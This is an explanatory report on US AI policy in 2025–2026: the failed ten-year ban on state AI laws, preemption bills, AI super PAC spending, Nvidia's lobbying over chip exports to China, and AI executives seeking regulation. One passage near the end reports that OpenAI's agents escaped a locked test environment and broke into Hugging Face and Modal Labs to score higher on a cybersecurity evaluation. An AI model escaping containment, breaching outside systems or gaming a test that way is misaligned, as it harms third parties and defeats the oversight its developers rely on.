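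Jay Obernolte, who sits on Guthrie's committee, gave a more modest account in Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). He called the clause "a messaging amendment" that its backers never expected to leave the committee, and said he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House. The proposal later lost 99 to 1, which may have given him a reason to play it down. Still, the public record suggests that the idea went from Thierer, a think-tank scholar, to Guthrie, the committee chair. This largely fits Kingdon's theory, since Thierer had a solution ready when Republicans had a bill they were determined to pass.

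### Voting for a clause without having read it

The bill passed by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, wrote on 3 June that she had not known about the ban and would have voted no if she had. The clause was about 450 words long, according to PolitiFact, and took up two of the bill's 1,037 pages.

Republican leaders finished the final version at 10:40 p.m., leaving members eight hours overnight to read it, according to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025). The AI clause had been public for eleven days, so the short reading time excuses only members who missed later changes. Brendan Boyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, had raised the clause in the debate, and it had been discussed at a House hearing the day before the vote, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads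 to US Senate* notes. Greene said she had trusted her Republican colleagues. Mike Flood of Nebraska made a similar admission about the bill's contempt-of-court clause, so the problem was not limited to AI.

Greene had not known the clause was in the bill, which is different from not understanding the technology. An aide could have explained the clause to her in ten minutes, and once she knew about it she had no trouble deciding. Her objections required no technical knowledge. She said that the clause violated states' rights and that Georgia might need laws to protect jobs. In the post that the Washington Examiner (2025) reprinted, she added that even the experts on AI "have no idea what it may be capable of".

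Whether a ten-year pause is safe depends partly on what AI will be able to do by 2035, which nobody could learn from the bill. According to MeriTalk, expert witnesses at a House hearing on AI that Greene chaired on 5 June generally agreed that a patchwork of state laws could limit innovation, but they could not predict what rules AI would need in a decade.

At the same hearing Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, misread the clause as asking states to pause enforcement rather than requiring them to. The House text said that no state "may enforce" its AI laws. His description was closer to the version Senate Republicans published that day, which let a state keep enforcing its laws if it gave up federal broadband money.

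### The case for the ban

Supporters mainly argued that companies could not work under 50 different sets of rules. Sacks called the ban the "correct small government position" and wanted moderate federal regulation that would help the United States win the AI race. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told NOTUS that he liked local control but that it "simply is not workable" for AI. Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate commerce committee, also feared that Democratic states would use regulation to "mandate woke AI". Companies mostly left the lobbying to trade groups such as INCOMPAS, whose members include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*.

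Supporters of the ban often cited the thousand or so AI bills before state legislatures. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), a fact-check for a consumer group, found that 219 of the 1,065 bills active in 2025 had become law by August. Of those 219, 62 per cent were in states that Trump had won. Another tracker, limited to bills that would regulate private companies in general, listed 56, of which six had passed.

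These figures show that companies did not face a thousand new laws, but they don't rule out the problem Thierer raised in testimony to the House. He warned of a "Sacramento Effect" of excessive state rules, named after California's capital. One demanding law in a large state can affect a developer everywhere, because the developer is unlikely to build a separate model for that state.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate is largely circular because the association supplied its own assumptions about how much faster adoption would be.

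### The case against the ban

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, broke with most of the industry by opposing the ban. In a New York Times article on 5 June 2025, he called the motives for it understandable but the ban itself "far too blunt an instrument". According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he argued that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year pause, which would prevent state legislators from acting even though there was no national plan. Anthropic would have had fewer laws to obey under the ban, so his objection deserves more weight than Andreessen's support. But a company with a reputation for safety also benefits when its chief executive asks for rules.

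Forty state attorneys general called the ban "irresponsible" (StateScoop, *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject ‘irresponsible’ state AI law moratorium*), and 17 Republican governors opposed it. More than 260 state legislators wrote that it would stop them protecting residents from deepfake scams, discrimination and job losses. Encode AI (2025) and other groups led a coalition of more than 140 organisations, many concerned with children's safety. The coalition argued that companies would get "no rules, no accountability, and total control". Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also appealed to senators.

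Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist with a popular podcast, gave airtime to the conservative activist Mike Davis, who told viewers to phone their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Conservatives' hostility to the industry predates ChatGPT. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) traces it to their belief that social media companies had stifled speech during the pandemic and around elections.

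### Why the Senate voted 99 to 1

The Senate's version made the ban a condition of federal broadband funding, and the parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted that this made it a budget matter. But Republicans could lose only three of their senators and still pass the bill, and at least four had reservations about the ban. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some valued their states' AI laws or feared for their states' broadband grants.

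Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was defending her state's law prohibiting the cloning of musicians' voices, and had campaigned for years for a federal law on children's online safety. On Sunday 29 June she agreed to a compromise with Cruz that cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, she agreed partly because she thought Cruz would then be more likely to advance her children's bill.

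That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis suggesting the exemptions might not protect those laws. The compromise would still have blocked state rules that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. On Monday more than 130 groups wrote to Congress opposing the new text, and Bannon and Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. By that night Blackburn had abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in proposing to delete the ban.

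*Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes Blackburn as saying that the provision could let big technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Her concern for children and creators matches LawAI's analysis, while her concern for conservatives sounds more like Bannon. Both kinds of pressure reached her on the same day, so it is impossible to say which mattered more.

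The vote took place after 4 a.m. on Tuesday. Its margin overstates how many senators opposed the ban. Rounds and Bernie Moreno had defended the ban four weeks earlier, but they voted to remove it, as did Cruz. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Once Blackburn withdrew from the compromise, the ban would probably have lost even with its supporters' votes, so they had little to gain from going on record for it. Cruz said that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", and that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stuck to it.

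Transformer describes the result as a victory more for opponents of the technology industry than for people worried about catastrophic risk, and guesses that a ban limited to laws like SB 1047 would have passed. Blackburn's behaviour supports this, since she accepted the compromise as long as she thought it preserved protections for children and artists.

Andreessen, Luckey and Sacks supported the ban, as did the leaders of both chambers of Congress, but it failed. Amodei opposed it, but neither the Associated Press nor Transformer mentions him in explaining the result. Blackburn and Hawley had their own reasons to oppose the ban and did not need him to persuade them.

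### The executive order and its effect on states

Supporters tried again in Congress that autumn, this time with Trump publicly asking for a ban. State attorneys general objected again, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list state laws that conflicted with national policy and withhold some broadband money from those states, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

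A president cannot repeal a state's law by executive order, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued four days after Trump signed the order. But the threat of lawsuits and lost money can influence a state. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one that EPIC said removed important safety and testing requirements. Industry had objected to the old law from early on, so the lawsuits may only have sped up its replacement.

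The administration opposed a Utah bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A White House office told the state senate's majority leader in February that the bill was "unfixable", and the senate did not pass it. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

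Famous technologists also seem to have had more success with the president than with the Senate. With Trump, as with Rishi Sunak in Britain, they had only one person to persuade. In May 2026, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Four days later, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported the billionaires' success.

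### Preemption bills in 2026

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, was narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. California's SB 53 already deals with two of these. States could still protect minors, make rules for businesses that use AI, and decide what AI their own agencies buy.

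Democrats won both chambers in November, and on the 19th Trahan published an outline that would reverse much of the bill's effect on states. It proposes "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Trahan has not released the full text, and Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said that companies wanted a harmonised national approach and that preemption was not an objective in itself. Fiefia opposed any long freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Butler argued that Congress should adopt the strongest existing state protections, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. If Congress did that, few states would have reason to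 go further, and companies would get most of the uniformity they want, though many would dislike having to meet such strong protections nationwide. By early December 2026, no federal statute had overridden state AI laws.

### Campaign money in the 2026 elections

Money doesn't explain the votes on the ban very well, although politicians may care more about Andreessen's money than about his opinions. Eight large technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying on all issues in the first half of 2025 (Issue One, 2025), and the ban still failed. The industry's first big political committee for AI, Leading the Future, started in August 2025, after the Senate vote.

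Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Its rival, Public First, started a few months later. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report, gives their totals:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
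| Best-known backers | Marc Andreessen; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's candidates won far more often, but many of them were in safe seats. A committee that backed only likely winners could have a high win rate without changing any results. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

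The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost despite this advantage, so his defeat is weaker proof of the industry's power than people often suggest. The campaign against him made OpenAI employees so angry that Brockman cancelled a second planned donation of $25 million.

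In the final weeks before the November election, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. She lost, as did most Republicans backed by AI super PACs, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores said that allying with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite" for a campaign. The results don't show that the industry's support hurt any candidate, because Republicans were losing across the country and some whom Public First had backed lost too.

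*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the contributions of Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz at $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Musk spent more than $445 million. This money may have bought access to politicians, but it did not reliably win their agreement. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won Florida's governorship and publicly supported state AI regulation.

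Election results are also a poor measure of whether donors get what they want most. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a donor who wants no law has to win over only 41 senators. Some members may keep quiet about AI because they saw what happened to Bores, and campaign finance records would not show that influence.

### Lawmakers' own AI investments

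In September 2026 the news site Sludge counted at least 105 members of Congress, about one in five, whose households held AI-related investments, as Common Dreams reported. They were 62 Republicans and 43 Democrats, and at least 44 of them sat on committees that deal with AI, chips or trade with China. The investments were worth between $75 million and $287 million in total, a wide range because members disclose holdings in bands. The husband of Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, held between $28.4 million and $134.9 million of that, so the total is a poor guide to what a typical member held.

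The White House has a similar problem. The Trichordist's *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself*, a blog post hostile to the ban, summarises a New York Times investigation that found Sacks had kept hundreds of AI and cryptocurrency investments that his policy work might benefit. Sacks's political views had also long favoured light regulation, and investors who believe in a technology tend both to buy shares in it and to oppose restrictions on it.

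The count of 105 members shows how common conflicts of interest are, but not whether they change anyone's position. Khanna's wife owns between $3.4 million and $8.4 million of AI stock, yet he supports blocking the development of superintelligence until stronger safeguards exist. Most of the money is in large companies such as Nvidia, Meta and Alphabet, which are also popular with investors who have no say over AI policy.

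A better test would compare how members with and without such investments voted on the same AI measure, accounting for party. The votes on the state-law ban don't allow this comparison because House members voted on an entire budget bill, mostly along party lines, and all but one senator voted the same way.

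## Jensen Huang and the rules on selling AI chips to China

On state AI laws, famous technologists had more success with President Trump than with the Senate. Chip exports depend even more on the president, because the Commerce Department can tighten or loosen the rules without a vote in Congress. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, spent much of 2025 trying to persuade Trump to let the company sell more chips to China. Trump relaxed the rules twice, and Congress dropped a measure that Nvidia opposed. A year later, Huang was answering senators' questions under oath, and congressional leaders had agreed to restore the restrictions in a stronger form.

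### Why the United States controls chip exports

Nvidia has more than 90 per cent of the market for the specialised chips developers need to train and run advanced AI, according to Business Standard's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump*. The same chips can serve a shopping website or a weapons programme. American law therefore lets the president restrict exports that could contribute significantly to another country's "military potential", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes a more specific worry that China's government deliberately adapts commercial technology for its armed forces. The controls are also meant to preserve the American lead in AI. They address the risk that a rival state will use powerful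 AI against the United States, but do little about fraud or developers losing control of their models.

When Washington tightened the limits in 2022 and 2023, Nvidia designed weaker chips for China that fell just below them. One of these was the H20, announced in November 2023. It has fewer processing cores than the chip it is based on, but it runs trained AI models well.

Huang's main contacts with Trump and Congress, and the decisions made around the same time, were as follows:

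| Date | Huang's contact | Decision on chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 April 2025 | Dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club | Reported pause in plans to restrict the H20, then a restriction on 9 April |
| 10 July 2025 | Meeting with Trump at the White House | By 15 July, a promise to license H20 sales again |
| August 2025 | Negotiation with Trump over revenue | Sales allowed in return for 15% of the proceeds |
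| 3 December 2025 | Meetings with Trump and Republican senators | GAIN AI Act left out of the defence bill; H200 sales allowed on 8 December |
| 1 and 3 December 2026 | House interview and Senate hearing | Leaders' agreement to put three chip bills in the defence bill |

### The H20 ban and its reversal

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that alarmed many people in Washington. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley called for controls on the H20 the next month, and officials were already preparing some. Then Huang attended the Mar-a-Lago dinner, where a seat cost $1 million. *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) cited two anonymous sources who said the White House put the controls on hold after the dinner.

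Feng and Allyn could not establish whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner. One source said Nvidia had promised to invest in American data centres, which might have mattered more than anything said at the dinner. Another person told them the Commerce Department office that writes the controls was understaffed.

Their report appeared on 9 April, the same day that, according to Nvidia (2025), the government told the company it would need a licence to sell H20s to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and related orders. If there was a pause, it lasted five days at most. Warren cited the dinner in 2026 when she asked why the administration had been lenient with Nvidia, but the dinner is poor evidence of influence because the government restricted H20 sales within a week of it.

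Huang then argued against the controls in public, telling journalists in May that they had been a failure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent under President Biden, while China had developed competing technology anyway. The lost market share shows that the controls hurt Nvidia, but not that they failed to slow Chinese AI. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, told Feng and Allyn that the H20 was better than many and perhaps most Chinese chips, and that China could not make enough of its own.

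Huang and Miller could both be right. Controls may leave Chinese developers short of computing power for several years while giving Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, the customers it needs to catch up. A legislator choosing between their arguments has to decide how much that delay matters. Huang knows a great deal about chips, but this is a national security question, and Nvidia has billions of dollars at stake.

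Five days after Huang's White House meeting in July, *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips* (Kurtenbach, 2025) reported that H20 sales could resume. Neither side disclosed what was discussed at the meeting, according to *The Art Of The GPU Deal* (The Next Platform, 2025). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the administration wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, according to *Trump’s U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). This was close to Huang's view that American companies should compete for Chinese customers instead of leaving them to Huawei.

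The research firm Rhodium Group doubted that the plan would work, because China was trying to rid itself of American technology. The Chinese government soon raised security concerns about the H20, which gave Chinese companies a reason not to buy it.

The best evidence of Huang's personal influence comes from Trump. According to Razdan in the South China Morning Post, Trump said in August that he had personally negotiated the revenue deal with Huang, whom he called a "brilliant guy". This establishes who settled the terms, but not that Huang had persuaded Trump to lift the ban.

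### The GAIN AI Act and influence that leaves no record

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote the GAIN AI Act to give American companies a chance to buy advanced chips before Nvidia could send them to China. Supporters tried to pass it as part of the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

On 3 December 2025 Huang met Trump, then met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee behind closed doors. The committee's Democrats, who were left out, asked for public testimony instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Huang told reporters that he supported export controls and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first". But on a visit to the Capitol around that time, he called Banks's bill, which would have guaranteed those companies first access, "detrimental"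 to the United States.

Senator Mike Rounds called the meeting "very healthy". John Kennedy of Louisiana, another Republican, skipped it because he did not consider Huang an objective source on whether to sell chips to China. The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025) quotes Kennedy as saying, "He's got more money than the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost ..."

Bloomberg reported that same day that Congress planned to remove the chip provisions from the defence bill, and called this a win for Nvidia's lobbying, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). The plan already existed when Huang met the senators, so that meeting probably did not cause it, and a longer campaign is a better explanation. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led a lobbying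 effort, with White House support, to remove the measure. Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Banks had a reason to blame lobbyists for his defeat, but Eastland also attributes it to them.

This kind of influence is harder to observe than the introduction of a bill, which has a text, a date and named sponsors. House and Senate leaders negotiate the final defence bill in private, so no member had to vote against putting American buyers first, and the finished law doesn't mention the idea. The public knows the clause was removed because it had been in an earlier version and reporters were following it. If a lobbyist persuades a committee chair never to introduce a bill, reporters may have nothing to find. The reported pause in April was similarly hard to observe, because officials had been working on the H20 controls privately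 for months.

A list of the bills and laws that Nvidia affected would therefore probably understate its influence. But people can easily credit a company with stopping something that was never going to happen. The claim that Nvidia stopped the GAIN AI Act is credible because a draft existed, Nvidia opposed it openly, and leaders removed it while the lobbying was under way.

### The H200 decision

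The day after Huang's visit, six senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have frozen the limits on chip exports for at least 30 months. They feared that Trump was about to relax the limits again. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China (Boak, 2025, *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*). The government would take 25 per cent of the sales.

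Trump's approval of the H200 is the clearest match between what Huang asked for and what Trump did. On 3 December Huang said that Chinese customers would not accept degraded chips and that Nvidia should offer them the most competitive ones it could. The H20 was a degraded chip, while the H200 was a standard product that Nvidia also sold in the United States. Trump approved the H200 five days after they met, but he held back Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips.

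The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a licence for a chip this powerful, but would now judge each application separately. Sellers had to certify that exports would not delay any American order. They could ship to China at most half as many chips as they had shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first.

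The rule therefore kept part of the GAIN AI Act's purpose, but as a condition that the administration could drop at any time. If Banks's bill had become law, removing the condition would have taken another act of Congress.

Opponents thought the conditions did not address the main problem. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a think tank, told a House committee in April that supplying China with the best AI chips was like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). There were also legal doubts, because the export control statute forbids charging for licences and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration collected its 25 per cent as an import tariff when the chips arrived from Taiwan for testing. The Congressional Research Service notes that chip companies may not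 want to challenge this in court, because they could lose their licences if they won. In practice, that left Congress to object.

Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported in late February that the decision had not yet led to any H200 sales in China. In November, Warren and Banks said the government had since approved exports of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Chinese buyers, some with reported military ties, according to Republic World's *US Senators Push Tougher China AI Chip Curbs Amid National Security Concerns*. Nvidia has now stopped selling H200s in China.

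### Trade, the stock market and Trump's own views

Trade bargaining explains part of the H20 reversal. That month the Commerce Department also lifted controls on chip design software, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American companies. The department had reportedly held back other controls during tariff talks. So officials were relaxing rules unrelated to Nvidia's products, and might well have relaxed the H20 rule without Huang. But trade bargaining doesn't explain why the government took a share of Nvidia's revenue, since that was not a concession by China.

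Nvidia's weight in the stock market explains the 2025 decisions less well. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that Nvidia's shares fell 6 per cent when the H20 restriction became public, but Trump kept the restriction for three more months. The market mattered more in November 2026, when Huang lost his job for 11 days. Trump acknowledged that falling share prices were part of why he supported Huang's return.

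Trump's views are harder to separate from Huang's influence, because they changed. He restricted chip exports to China in his first term, and in his second he treated them as something to sell. He also said he had once considered breaking up Nvidia, but by the summer of 2025 he was praising Huang, probably partly because Huang had access to him. But Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips, so Huang's influence had limits.

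Money may have helped too. Nvidia donated $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom a couple of months before the H200 decision, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. Trump's investment accounts also hold millions of dollars of Nvidia stock. The White House says outside institutions manage the accounts independently and denies any conflict of interest. The timing of the donation is a good reason to investigate but not evidence of an exchange.

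The evidence suggests that Huang had more effect on which chips Trump released than on whether Trump would bargain over chips at all.

### How the restrictions returned in 2026

Congress wanted tighter controls well before Huang got into trouble. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act in January 2026. The original House bill would have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences by passing a joint resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, so this would have been a weak check on a president who wanted the sale. Banks's stronger version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

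Two other bills were advancing at the same time. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require advanced chips sent abroad to be trackable, to stop buyers diverting them to China. An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that tracking was untested and might be impossible. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the new defence bill, as Nvidia had done successfully a year earlier.

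On 29 October, according to Lau and colleagues, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang a Chinese asset who was close to Jensen Huang. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and large Nvidia customer already suspected of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Jensen Huang admitted an affair with her but denied giving her sensitive information or believing that she was a spy. China rejects the allegation.

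By 9 November the Senate's version of the defence bill contained all three measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House had not endorsed them, but it had added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act on Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres. In 2025 it had supported Nvidia's effort to get the GAIN AI Act removed. Losing the White House's support may have hurt Nvidia as much as the scandal did.

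### The Senate hearing of 3 December 2026

Huang spent nearly 12 hours with House members on 1 December and appeared in public before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. He told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. He blamed a complicated supply chain and said the diversion happened among "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them. He also said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, though the Justice Department is still investigating.

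Warren asked about a November 2025 interview in which Huang had said that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of chips to China. Huang replied that the company had not believed at the time that Megaspeed was diverting them. But according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, after it appeared unwilling to let Nvidia inspect all its boxes of chips. Huang said he could not recall when he had learned of this.

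Huang gave that assurance a few weeks before Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act, when members had few independent ways of checking where Nvidia's chips had gone. Ignorance may not protect the company, because export law treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as knowledge, as The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* points out.

Kennedy asked whether an affair with an executive whose company was buying billions of dollars' worth of chips had raised any red flags. Huang said it had not, and that he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about it. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, said Huang's "cozy, backscratching relation with the president" had compromised national security. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, told Huang, "I don't believe a single word that you say," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges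 chip smuggling to China*. Less than three months after Huang signed a voluntary AI accord with Trump, Warren concluded that Congress had to regulate AI companies by law.

The testimony does not seem to have changed support for any bill. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, was the last leader who had to agree to the three measures, and Eastland's anonymous sources say he did so shortly before opening the hearing. The scandal that led to the hearing probably did increase support. In November the Republican leaders of both chambers spoke favourably of new limits, a year after most of their party had kept quiet about the H200. They had another reason to act, since Democrats had just won both chambers and would write their own version in January.

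The January committee vote suggests that the measures already had broad support. The obstacle in 2025 was that leaders could drop a popular clause in private with few consequences. With Huang on national television, doing so again would have been embarrassing. Nvidia had also weakened its objection to the Chip Security Act on 30 November, when it announced that it would require some foreign customers to use software that can track where its chips are.

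As of 4 December, Congress had not published or passed the final defence bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign it because he wants the military spending it contains. The ban on Blackwell sales would mostly forbid what Trump already says he opposes, but it would also prevent him from allowing the sales after a meeting with Huang.

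## Autumn 2026: company heads ask for regulation and Congress passes none

In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking the government for more restrictions on their companies, whereas Jensen Huang had spent 2025 asking for fewer on his. On 29 September 2026 Huang, Dario Amodei and other executives had lunch with President Trump at the White House, and six companies promised to regulate themselves. The same day, a Republican senator stopped the Senate from passing an AI safety bill, and Congress had still not passed one by early December.

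### What the companies asked for in June

The requests for regulation began before the summer's attacks. On 2 June, in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders, OpenAI published *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which proposed federal rules for frontier models (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). OpenAI argued that the federal government has abilities no company can replicate, such as access to classified intelligence.

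About a week later, Amodei published his own proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted compulsory tests for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and he wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous model.

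The government soon showed that it could do this without a new law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic, which says it had about 90 minutes' warning, could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. The partisan website Freedom Bunker gives this account in *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next model too. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. It cites two legal scholars who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent and less stable than a statute. A company that has been restricted this way has a commercial reason to want written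 rules, whether or not it believes AI could cause a catastrophe.

That summer Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the American securities industry oversees its own brokers. Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea.

### From the Hugging Face attack to Amodei's essay

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own training, and that Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

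A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at first, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the next day it had more than 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help develop the technical and political means for a slowdown in case it became necessary, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. OpenAI's own statement, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, was similarly cautious and placed the need for a slower pace "at some point in the future".

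The White House responded on 4 August, when officials met the main AI companies and produced a voluntary framework for frontier models, but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about this. A month later the details were still secret. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right had asked for them, and the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued to get them, as LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

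In the second week of September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan. On 9 September, OpenAI emailed congressional offices, urging them to act immediately on safety legislation.

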